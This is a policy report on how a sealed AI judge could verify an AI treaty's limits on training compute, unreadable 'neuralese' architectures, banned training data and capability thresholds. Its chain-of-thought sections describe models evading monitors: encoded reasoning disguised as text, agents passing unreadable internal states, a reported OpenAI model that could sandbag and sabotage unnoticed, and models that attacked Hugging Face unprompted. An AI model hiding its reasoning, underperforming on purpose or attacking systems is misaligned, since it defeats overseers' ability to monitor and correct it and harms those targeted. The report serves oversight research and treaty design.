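| Limit and effect | Above 10²⁵: notification and safety duties | Above 10²⁶: reporting duties | Above 10²⁴: banned; above 10²²: advance approval |
| Failed experiments | Left out if people only learned from them | Not mentioned | Large searches for good settings count if they update weights |
| Generated data | Counts, including rejects, unless public | Not mentioned | Not in the definition of a training run |
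| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts, perhaps as a separate run |
| Further training of an existing model | Counts for the same developer; one-third test for others | Counts | Separate limit of 10²³ |
| Teacher models | Left out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Merged models | All their compute counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Permitted error | 30% | None stated | None stated |

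The limits are hard to compare because their counting rules differ. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals, four of which specify a level of compute to ban. MIRI's limit is the lowest at 10²⁴ FLOP, and Aguirre's is one of two at 10²⁷. Aguirre's limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, but it applies to a much larger total, which includes the compute used for every teacher model and its data.

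Even a careful list of what counts as compute will go out of date. Erben and colleagues say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. They suggest counting everything that directly contributes to updating the weights and listing the exceptions, so that a new technique counts until someone decides otherwise. Compute is also becoming a weaker guide to what a model can do, which affects whether a treaty should use a compute limit at all.

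### One project, several totals

Suppose a treaty bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a state's records show a project with three parts. The initial run took 8×10²⁴ FLOP. Generating some of the training data with another model took 1.5×10²⁴, and reinforcement learning took 2×10²⁴. The state published none of the data, and both sides accept all three figures.

| Counting rule | Total (×10²⁴ FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? |
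|---|---|---|
| Initial run only | 8.0 | No |
| California Legislature | 10.0 | No, exactly at the limit |
| Scher and colleagues, stages as one run | 10.0 | No, exactly at the limit |
| Scher and colleagues, stages as separate runs | 8.0 and 2.0 | No |
| European Commission | 11.5 | Yes |
| European Commission, if the state had published the data | 10.0 | No, exactly at the limit |
| Casper and colleagues | 11.5, plus any failed runs and teachers | Yes |

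The table applies only the counting rules because the initial run alone is eight times MIRI's limit. An inspecting state could reasonably claim a breach and the inspected state could reasonably deny it, even if they agreed on what the chips did. The judge can't settle that dispute by examining the evidence more carefully.

Estimation error makes the verdict even less certain. The Commission accepts an estimate if the company believes it is accurate to within 30%. If the estimate is 11.5×10²⁴, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8 to 15×10²⁴, and even the narrowest total, 8×10²⁴, could be 10.4×10²⁴. The verdict is therefore inconclusive under every rule in the table. The judge couldn't give a firm answer for any estimate between about 7.7×10²⁴ and 1.43×10²⁵.

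The Commission allows so much error partly because companies have to make estimates before training ends. Crossing the line in the EU also has milder consequences, since a company can still argue that its model isn't among the most capable. A judge with complete logs should do much better, at least for the initial run, where it can count tokens and weights. If it knows that part to within 3% and the other two only to within 30%, the lowest possible total is (7.76 + 1.05 + 1.4)×10²⁴, or 10.2×10²⁴. That is still above the limit, so under the Commission's counting rule the judge could answer "yes". The parties therefore need great precision only about the largest items.

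More precision doesn't help when the total is exactly 10²⁵, because even the smallest error can change the answer. The parties could avoid some of these cases by defining the total as the figure an agreed formula produces from the logs. The judge would then not have to estimate a separate true total, though it would still need accurate numbers to put into the formula.

### A question the judge could answer

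With those choices made, the question might read:

> Using the files State A deposited for this inspection, add up the operations that Annex 1 counts for each model that anyone in State A's jurisdiction trained between 1 January and 30 June 2028. Include all sites, and start from the model's first training run. Does any model's total exceed 10²⁵ FLOP? Answer "yes" if the lowest total the files support for any model is above the limit. Answer "no" if the highest total they support for every model is at or below the limit. Otherwise answer "inconclusive".

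The parties should fix the limit in advance, because an inspecting state that could keep asking with different numbers would soon work out the secret total. Annex 1 could then contain these rules:

- Count all operations in initial training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including the model's attempts at tasks.
- If any of a batch of generated data went into training, count the compute for the whole batch, even if the developer published it.
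- If a model starts from existing weights or merges them, add the compute behind those weights, counting any shared ancestor once.
- Leave out the training of teacher models.
- Leave out tests and abandoned runs, unless someone used their weights or data in a later model.
- Count each operation as one, or as its 16-bit equivalent if that is higher.

This version leaves the distillation loophole open. States that want to close it might do better with a separate data rule on whose outputs a model may learn from.

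Under this annex, the project above comes to 11.5×10²⁴ FLOP. The judge's remaining work is mostly to trace which jobs fed which model, and some of that needs judgment. For example, a developer may test a model with thousands of hostile prompts and later train it on the transcripts. The compute used for those tests then counts, even though they were ordinary safety tests when the engineers ran them. A "batch" also needs a boundary. Otherwise, a developer could split its generated data into tiny batches and count only the useful ones.

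The last difficulty is jobs that the judge can't identify. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a state records what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s could do about 1.56×10²⁶ operations in the six months the question covers, so a run of 10²⁵ operations would need at least 6% of their time. If the judge can explain more than 94% of that time, the remainder is too small for such a run, unless part of the run took place in an earlier period. But the allowance for unexplained time has to cover all of a country's chips, so for a state with a million H100s, the judge would have to answer "inconclusive" if it couldn't explain more than about 0.06% of chip time.

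## Can a judge tell whether a model's design is prohibited?

A treaty can ban a model design regardless of the model's size, so the judge has to examine how engineers built the model rather than how much compute they used. Researchers most want to restrict designs that let a model reason in a form people can't read. Negotiators could write such a ban as a list of forbidden architectures, a limit on a number calculated from the network's structure, or a requirement about the reasoning itself. The judge would need different evidence for each version, and the same model could pass one and fail another.

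### Why some researchers want models to think in writing

Before answering a hard question, a leading language model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, that it can refer back to as it continues. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described this as an opportunity for safety, because people or other AI systems can check the text for plans to misbehave. The 41 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

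Their argument depends on how a transformer, the standard design for language models, works. A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps per token. On a long enough problem, it has to write intermediate results into the text. Models also struggle to keep information out of the text when told to, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025).

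Investigators have already relied on such text. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Peter Wildeford of the think tank AI Policy Network said the models' chains of thought were one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

Some newer designs let a model reason with less written text. COCONUT, from Meta, feeds the network's final internal state back into its first layer as if it were a word. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before producing each token. Other designs use invented tokens with no link to human language, or save internal states as memories. Researchers often call reasoning of this kind "neuralese".

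### Listing forbidden architectures

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, MIRI working paper, 2026) gives sample rules for an agreement between the United States, China and others. One would have them "refrain from developing frontier AI with neuralese architectures". To apply it, a judge would need a list describing those architectures to compare with the model's code.

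Two competent judges would agree on whether a plain copy of COCONUT is prohibited. They might disagree about a looped transformer, because looping can be harmless. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth of calculation as running 120 layers once, and nobody proposes to ban the 120-layer model. A broad name such as "text diffusion model" can also cover designs that differ in ways that matter to the decision. These models revise a whole passage in repeated steps, and some pass only words from one step to the next, while others also pass internal states.

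A list also goes out of date quickly. In August 2026, researchers published the "full-bandwidth transformer", which can carry unreadable internal states forward alongside ordinary text. A list finished in July would not have included it. Negotiators could add "and similar designs", but then the judge would have to decide what counts as similar.

### Measuring the calculation between readable points

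A structural measure describes a design by how much the network can compute between points that people can read, rather than by name. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) at Google DeepMind proposed one, opaque serial depth, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the length of the longest chain of calculations that a model can do without passing through something interpretable, such as a written word.

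To calculate it, an analyst writes the model's computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations on one or two numbers, and marks the points that people can read. The depth is the longest path through the circuit that passes no marked point. Many circuits compute the same function *f*, so the definition uses the shallowest:

depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of length(*P*))

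The definition also limits the circuit's size. Otherwise almost any model would look shallow, because a giant table of every possible input and output would count as a shallow circuit.

Operations that can run at the same time add little depth. Adding 1,024 numbers takes ten steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out upper limits on the depth of four of Google's Gemma 3 models by hand, and wrote a program that calculates such limits in seconds.

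| Model | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program's figures are about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) allow more powerful basic operations and get a depth of 1,954 for the smallest model. Three careful calculations for the same model therefore differ by almost a factor of three, so a treaty would have to specify the method. Sheffield and colleagues suggest stating a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both.

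They also give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, where *d* is the count of numbers that represent each token inside the network and *S* is the length of the text in tokens:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

For 60 layers, *d* = 4,096 and a text of about a million tokens, this gives a depth of 60 × (48 + 20 + 17) = 5,100. Doubling *d* raises the depth only to 5,340. Running the whole stack three times per token raises it to about 15,300, and 1,000 steps of COCONUT-style reasoning raise it to about 5.1 million.

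This leaves a wide gap for a limit, like the one between weapons plutonium and reactor plutonium. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any secret one had more than twice that. They estimate that ordinary scaling raises depth by a factor of about 1.22 a year. If the limit were 50 times the depth of Gemma 3 1B, or about 98,000, even a model with a depth of 34,000 would take about five years to reach it at that rate.

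### Deciding what counts as readable

The analyst still has to decide which points are readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this takes judgment. Sheffield and colleagues propose three conditions:

- the model first learned to produce its output at that point by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images;
- nobody has since added new kinds of output, such as invented tokens or raw internal states;
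- nobody has changed the model so that it treats the output as a different type of data.

The third condition is meant to catch designs that disguise a model's internal state as readable text. For example, a developer could train a model to translate its internal state into a long passage of English and back again at every step. The text would look like reasoning but would really encode numbers. A judge could detect this from the training code, which would show that the developer had rewarded the model for reconstructing its internal state. Two judges could disagree about less obvious cases. Sheffield and colleagues expect that people can apply the conditions reliably, though a novel architecture would need more human judgment.

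They also consider a simpler test, which counts a point as readable if only a few bits pass through it at a time. Judges would rarely disagree when applying this test, but it would allow models that reason in invented tokens.

The judge would therefore need the model's code, the records of its training methods and the settings under which the state runs it. It needs the settings because some looped models can run a different number of loops for each question. With these, a sealed judge could check the design directly. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that outsiders who can't see the design could check a company's reported depth through staff interviews and whistleblowing.

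The verdict question might read:

> For each general-purpose model that State A trained or used between 1 January and 30 June 2028, calculate the opaque serial depth from the deposited files, using the method in Annex 2. Use the shallowest valid circuit that you or State A can supply. Is any model's depth more than 50 times that of Gemma 3 1B? Answer "inconclusive" if the only models that might exceed this limit are ones whose files don't show which points are readable.

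State A, the inspected state, may supply a circuit because nobody can feasibly find the shallowest one for a large network. It knows its own design best and has a strong incentive to find a shallow circuit, and the judge only has to check that the circuit computes the same function as the network. Any valid circuit below the depth limit proves compliance, but one above it doesn't prove a violation, because a shallower circuit may exist.

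### What a depth limit misses

The table below compares several designs under a ban on "recurrent" models (those that feed an internal state back into the network) and under the depth measure. The depths follow Sheffield and colleagues' method.

| Design | Ban on "recurrent" models | Opaque serial depth | Can people follow its reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT-style model, 1,000 steps | Forbidden | About 1,000 times one pass | No |
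| Mamba, which carries an internal state from word to word | Forbidden | Moderately higher than a transformer's | Probably about as well as a transformer's |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Allowed | High, mostly because of a harmless calculation | Depth is a misleading guide |
| Text diffusion that passes on only words | Judges may differ | Low | Perhaps less well than ordinary written reasoning |
| DiffusionGemma, which also passes on internal states | Judges may differ | High | Mostly, according to its researchers |
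| Transformer whose writing has become gibberish | Allowed | Low | No |

Mamba has only a moderate depth because a circuit can do its calculation mostly in parallel. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two small balancing calculations in each of 61 layers add about 12,200 to the depth. Each handles 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't hide reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this added depth a flaw in their definition. The flaw would matter if the limit were close to the depth of ordinary models, but it doesn't with a limit of 98,000.

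The gibberish case is deliberate. Sheffield and colleagues wanted a measure that people could apply before training begins, so the measure ignores how training later changes the writing. Depth is also a poor guide to groups of models. Redwood Research warns that agents could communicate unreadably by sharing parts of their stored internal states, with only a small increase in depth.

### Testing the monitorability clause

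Cankaya's sample rule also requires the parties to maintain monitorable chains of thought, and a footnote defines "monitorable". This requirement concerns behaviour. The table covers each part of the definition separately.

| What the definition requires | What it leaves open | A version that a judge could test |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot perform its tasks without the chain of thought | Which tasks? Models answer easy questions without one | Scores on agreed hard tasks fall by a stated amount when the model may not write |
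| The text accurately reflects the AI's goals and actions | Nobody has an independent record of a model's goals | A reader can usually tell from the text whether testers planted a hint in the question |
| Human supervisors can understand it in "quasi-real time" | Which supervisors, and how quickly? | An agreed AI grader can follow a stated share of samples |
| Communication between agents is also monitorable | Does a shared memory count as communication? | Agents exchange and store only text |

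As written, the first requirement would probably put every current model in breach, because each can do some tasks without writing out steps. The judge can check only the last requirement mainly from code. For the others, it has to run the model, because two developers could use identical code with different training data and get one model that writes clear steps and another that writes nonsense. That difference is in the weights, and nobody can yet read it from them directly.

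Two judges using the same questions and grader should get similar scores, but they could disagree about what the scores mean. If a model does badly without written reasoning, it may need that reasoning, or it may be performing below its ability. Extra training could bring out the ability it already has, but might also add new ability. Any test of what a model can do has these problems.

A judge could also paraphrase the model's reasoning after each step and let the model continue from the paraphrase. If the model does as well as before, it probably wasn't relying on a code hidden in the wording. Sheffield and colleagues say this works only if the paraphrasing is frequent, because otherwise the model could reason in code for a while and then state the result plainly. Paraphrasing can also hurt an honest model's performance, for instance by removing words that express doubt.

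A more serious drawback of the readability grader is that a state could train its models to write text that the grader scores highly. Korbak's talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, mentions work by Bowen Baker of OpenAI suggesting that using a monitor's judgments as a training reward makes reasoning harder to monitor. The clause could therefore encourage neat text that no longer reflects how the model reached its answer.

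OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, shows how much the choice of rule matters. Kahn reports that part of it uses recurrent depth, another name for looping, so a ban on looped models would forbid it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, said that Astra's depth was less than twice GPT-4's. It would therefore almost certainly fall within the limit proposed above.

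Astra might well fail a behavioural clause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. But OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in code, and found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

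### Is the ban worth its cost?

Unreadable designs may be more efficient or more capable. Looping can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, according to Kahn. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, who built a looped model, say that looping needs no specialised training data and can capture reasoning that is hard to put into words. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* uses the term "monitorability tax" for everything a developer gives up by staying readable. Each developer may abandon readable reasoning for fear that its rivals will, even if all of them would prefer to keep it. This is the best argument for a treaty, because a state can more easily accept the disadvantages of readable designs if its rival has to accept them too.

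The other main objection is that banning certain designs doesn't keep a model's written reasoning meaningful. Three of the four threats Korbak lists can affect an ordinary transformer: drift away from clear English, training that directly shapes the reasoning, and training that shapes it indirectly. Pachocki also expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Sheffield and colleagues accept that depth is only a proxy, but think keeping it low will make it easier for researchers to keep reasoning readable.

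A ban might also outlast its purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) preferring designs that need written reasoning, all else equal, but only until researchers can understand models' internal states about as well as they understand written reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) argues that DiffusionGemma keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such methods will work as well on larger models. The parties could give the ban an expiry date that they can extend.

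In the online debate *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, the first writer prefers a test of results, under which companies could use only models that can't complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching them. Any monitoring method would be allowed, so a company could adopt an unreadable design if it had found another way to understand it. A second writer objects that by the time anyone can run the test, the company has paid for the model and will dispute every result. The first writer answers that it is easier to stop a design once there is evidence against it, and the second warns that clear evidence may take several generations of models to appear.

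The objection to testing results is stronger between states, because a government that has spent months training a model is unlikely to abandon it over a disputed test score. Under a depth limit, the inspected state can ask for a verdict before training starts, when the design is still easy to change. The same reply suggests pairing a rule on architecture with a duty to disclose the results of monitoring tests, without a pass mark. A sealed judge could rule on depth and report the test results only as "better", "similar" or "worse" compared with the last inspection. States would have less reason to polish their models' writing if a poor result weren't a breach.

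## Can a judge tell whether a model was trained on banned data?

Limits on compute and on design both leave a state free to train a small, ordinary model on data about pathogens. Negotiators who want to prevent this could restrict the training data instead. They would have to decide whether to ban particular files, sources or subjects, and each kind of ban needs different evidence.

### Files, sources and subjects

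A file ban forbids training on listed files, such as a particular database of virus sequences. Ordinary software can check for these files by matching, much as it would check models against an approved list. Hashes find only exact copies, so the software also has to look for overlapping passages. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, 2026) ran such a search because they needed documents that a language model had never seen. They compared candidate documents with 8.3 tebibytes of training data and removed 156 that shared at least 40 consecutive words with it. They concede that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain. Once a treaty fixes the minimum overlap, two judges should reach the same answer.

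A source ban forbids data from a stated origin, such as a rival's military archive or the outputs of any model above the compute limit. The judge may not be able to tell where a text came from by reading it, so it needs download logs, purchase contracts and records of which job generated which data. Developers have not always kept these records in a form that others could check. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) argued that developers tended to make general claims about their data that nobody could verify.

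Copies are the main difficulty in wording a source ban. A page from the archive may also appear on a public website, and the state may have taken it from there. If "source" means where the developer got the file, a judge can tell from the records whether the ban covers the page, but the records often aren't enough if it means where someone first wrote the text.

A subject ban forbids data about a topic, for example methods for making a virus spread more easily. The relevant passage might be in a journal, a forum post or a student's notes, so no list of files or websites can cover the whole topic. Somebody has to read the data and decide what it is about, so states would need an AI judge for this ban more than for the other two.

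### Why the judge should read the data and not test the model

Researchers use a method called membership inference to guess whether a developer trained a model on a given document. They test the finished model, which usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than similar text that wasn't in the data.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that tests for whether a model was trained on a particular text are not sound evidence. An accuser has to show that the test result would be unlikely if the developer had not used the text, but outsiders can't train the same model without it to find out. Comparing the text with newer documents doesn't work, because they differ in topic and style. Comparing it with its own unpublished drafts ignores the effect of publication on the rest of the web. Suppose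 J. K. Rowling had chosen the name Harry Potter at random over Leo Osborne. A model that had never been trained on the novels would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, news stories and fan pages about him.

Zhang and colleagues accept some kinds of proof, such as a model reproducing a long passage word for word, or a statistical watermark that the owner put into the text. The owner can also plant a canary, a random string. If the owner picks the string from *N* possibilities and the model never trained on it, the probability that the model ranks it among the *k* easiest to predict is at most *k*/*N*. A state could plant canaries in its own archives to find out whether a rival had trained on them, though careful data cleaning might remove the canaries.

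Later experiments mostly support the argument about single documents. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training of an open model with 1 billion weights, swapping in one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The original model gave them an almost perfect comparison, an advantage that no accuser has. Their main test still identified only 3.8% of the used documents when they allowed false alarms on 1% of the unused ones. Scientific papers that the model had never trained on also became easier for it to predict, just because it had trained on similar ones.

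Whole collections were much easier to detect. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the developer had used a collection, but it took 87 when the test compared the model with a copy saved before the final stage of training. A sealed judge would have such copies in its evidence file, so it could use this test to cross-check compliance with a source ban.

Repetition also makes training data easier to detect, but the evidence on how much is mixed. Banaei and colleagues detected most papers once they had appeared in training four to eight times. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) found no clear signal from sentences until they had appeared more than 1,000 times. Banaei and colleagues probably needed fewer repetitions because they had a near-perfect comparison model and tested whole papers.

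Courts have not needed tests of a model to establish what it was trained on. According to *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), the American court that ruled on Anthropic's use of books in 2025 relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions. A sealed judge would have far more documents than a court, including the training data itself.

### Tying a model to its declared data

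The judge's reading is worth little if the state trained on something else. Complete evidence is a large assumption where data is concerned, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, show how the parties could partly justify it:

1. The developer hashes every item in its data set and combines the hashes, together with a random number it chooses, into one number called a seed.
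2. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Changing one character anywhere gives a completely different order, so nobody can train on secret data and afterwards find an innocent data set that fits the result.
3. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights.
4. The inspector checks that each copy is unusually good at predicting the data that came just before it, because models briefly overfit to what they have just seen. A 1% sample of the data is enough.
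5. If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the inspector repeats it and compares the weights.

Without the repeated stretches, the new checks used about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Choi and colleagues tested the method on a model with 124 million weights, tiny by current standards. They left open how to keep the data confidential during the check, the problem a sealed judge is meant to solve.

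The method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few short stretches of training. That hardly matters for a compute limit, but a small amount of text on the banned subject can defeat a subject ban. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the training data doesn't exist until the model produces it.

### How well software recognises a subject

Developers who remove dangerous subjects from their training data face the same task as the judge, so their results are the best available guide to how it would perform. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reported the most detailed test in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), where they tried to produce models that knew little about biological weapons. Their filter first searched each document for 6,178 technical terms that another model had extracted from relevant papers. Documents with at least two of these terms went to a classifier,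 a small model trained on expert-labelled examples. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged.

The strict filter removed 8.42% of the documents from pretraining, the first and longest stage, and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. The keyword search found 98% of the relevant documents in the test sets, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The test sets contained many ordinary biology papers, which are easy to confuse with dangerous ones. Using the classifier in the final stage cut the share removed to 4.96%, and the finished models had about equally little dangerous knowledge. So estimates of how much banned material a data set contains can differ by almost a factor of two between two reasonable filters.

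Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested six classifiers at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. F1 scores measure how accurately a filter flags relevant text, but the two teams' scores aren't directly comparable because each used its own test.

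| Work | Subject removed | F1 of the filter | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology relevant to weapons | 0.61–0.73 (keywords only) | Right answers fell from 43.2% to 34.7%, where guessing gives 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | Four kinds of weapon | 0.94 | Right answers fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25% |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 0.94 for documents, 0.89 for single tokens | Close to guessing on two medical exams |

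In Chen and colleagues' test, the best classifier was a large model that followed a written definition of harmful content. It scored an F1 of 0.96. But when they added it as a second step in filtering real data, the results were worse than with a smaller classifier alone. They suspect that the test documents, which a model had written, were unlike real ones, and that harm is hard to define in a prompt. A sealed judge would also be a large model working from a written definition, so the annex should contain many labelled examples, and the parties should test the judge on real documents.

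They also have to decide how much text to judge at a time, since a mostly harmless document can include a dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from fragments quoted in English pages. When they removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, their largest model became as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. Removing whole documents weakened it much less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with a 30th of the compute.

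Companies' existing filters may not help a judge. O'Brien and colleagues found that developers who mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed or how well the filtering had worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, but leaves tailored detection of individual harms for future work.

### Naming a subject without teaching it

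Scher and Thiergart consider it fairly easy to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data but harder to verify that a state has done so. They add that countries would have to define the knowledge before training, and defining it precisely risks spreading it. Negotiators could keep the definition secret inside the sealed environment, but then the inspected state would have to obey a rule it couldn't read.

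The US National Nuclear Security Administration dealt with a similar problem when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for conversations about nuclear weapons, written so that it could be shared outside classified settings. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, but in real use it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. This shows that a shareable list can work, though an agency and a company in the same country have more reason to trust each other than two rival states do.

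Another option is to define the banned data more broadly. A ban on virology papers about transmission between mammals would cover the dangerous details without identifying them, much as the 500-gram threshold for plutonium revealed nothing about any warhead. But it would also remove a lot of useful science from the training data.

For biology, experts could do most of the classifying in advance. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of biological data, modelled on laboratory safety levels, with stricter access as the data become more useful for dangerous AI capabilities. More than 100 researchers support the framework, which is meant to leave most biological data open (Axios, *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). If a treaty adopted such levels, a panel could assign each data set a level once, and the judge would only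 have to match files against the panel's list.

The obvious drawback is delay in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that the framework might have restricted much of the early research on the virus, such as studies of how mutations helped it enter cells. A ban on training would do less harm than a limit on access, because scientists could still read the data. But they couldn't use a model trained on it, so the panel would need a fast way to grant exceptions.

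### When every document looks harmless

Some training data can defeat a subject ban even though no single document breaks it. The clearest case is text generated by a model that was trained on banned material. Negotiators could judge such text only by its content, like any other text, or they could ban training on the outputs of any model that was trained on banned data.

A judge can trace the ancestry of data that a state generated itself, using the same job logs that show how much compute the generation took. It can't do this for web pages, many of which now contain unlabelled text from unknown models. A rule based on ancestry can also ban harmless data. Rathi and Radford cite work in which researchers suppressed a model's knowledge of a subject and then trained a new model on its outputs. The new model performed about as well as one trained only on harmless data.

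Of the two rules, only an ancestry rule would catch subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a model to be obsessed with, say, cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too, though a judge reading the data would have found only digits.

The effect seems to be fragile, however. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. In one test, the share of answers naming the wolf as a favourite animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was only about 13% without the standard opening instructions that the model had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all of the model's weights and not just a small add-on. These experiments passed on preferences, so they are little evidence that numbers could teach a model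 virology. A state that wanted to smuggle in a trait would have more reliable methods. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so treaty drafters shouldn't dismiss the effect.

Textbook facts that are dangerous only in combination are a harder problem, because each passage would pass any filter and a capable model might combine the facts itself. Scher and Thiergart warn that filtering may be unworkable for advanced AI for this reason. Judging individual documents can't settle whether a model has combined the facts, because that is a question about the model's abilities.

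A judge could still look for unusual selection of training data. O'Brien and colleagues included an unusually large share of scientific papers in the final stage of training their unfiltered model so that it would do well on questions about biological threats. A treaty could limit how far a state may raise the share of a listed field, such as virology, above its share in an agreed reference collection. The judge could then settle part of the question by counting, but the limit would also catch a state building a good medical assistant.

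### A question with a tolerance

A subject ban that allowed no banned text at all would put every state in breach. Suppose 1% of the passages in a state's raw data are on a banned subject, and its filter finds 98% of them. About 0.02% of the remaining passages are then still on the subject, despite an honest effort. The question therefore needs a tolerance, for example 0.1%:

> For each data set State A used to train a model between 1 January and 30 June 2028, draw 100,000 passages of 1,000 tokens at random, or take all of them if there are fewer. Use the labelled examples in Annex 3 to judge which passages are about a subject listed there. Answer "yes" if more than 0.13% of the passages are about a listed subject for any data set. Answer "no" if fewer than 0.07% are for every data set. Otherwise answer "inconclusive".

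The gap around 0.1% allows for chance variation in the sample. Each state could supply one of two random numbers used to draw the sample, so that neither could control it, as with the key that signs Sandia's templates. The judge must also make very few mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless passage in a thousand, those errors alone would add about 100 to the count and no state could get a clear "no". It should therefore reread every passage it flags.

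The question is asked of each data set separately because a small, concentrated amount of banned text may be enough to undo the filtering. *DETER* (2026) reports that a model trained without medical text learned to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model after training on about 100,000 tokens of it, roughly the length of a novel. But in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, filtered models still did badly on questions about biological threats after further training on about 300 million tokens. Those experiments measured answers to specific questions, which may recover more slowly than general familiarity with a field. If negotiators plan for the lower figure, a 0.1% limit would force a state to hide those 100,000 tokens among about 100 million others.

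The same percentage allows far more in pretraining, where 0.1% of a 500-billion-token data set is 500 million tokens. A state could use that whole allowance at the end of training, when it would have the most effect, unless the treaty also required the seeded random order that Choi and colleagues propose. Reinforcement learning has no data set to shuffle in advance, so the judge would have to sample the model's attempts and the tasks that prompted them.

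## Can a judge tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold?

Limits on compute, design and data are indirect ways of keeping dangerous abilities out of AI models. A treaty could limit the abilities themselves by setting a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers a duty, such as stopping training or guarding the weights more closely. The threshold would apply to a small model that turned out to be dangerous but not to a large harmless one. A sealed judge could run the model and record what it did, and other judges would agree with the record. But the parties care about what the model could do for somebody else under other conditions.

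### From a dangerous ability to a test score

Negotiators might choose between a clause about any model that "could substantially help a novice build a weapon" and one about any model that scores above 60% on a named biology test. The judge can settle the test clause by running the test and counting the right answers. But each step from the weapon clause to the test clause loses something:

- Answers replace actions. Building a weapon takes practical work, and a model that knows the theory may be bad at explaining why an experiment failed.
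- The model's score replaces the novice's success. "Help" means that the novice does better with the model than without it, and a score contains no such comparison.
- A result under one set of conditions replaces "could".
- The figure of 60% replaces "substantially".

A model might therefore pass the test because it had memorised similar questions, or fail it and still be an excellent laboratory coach.

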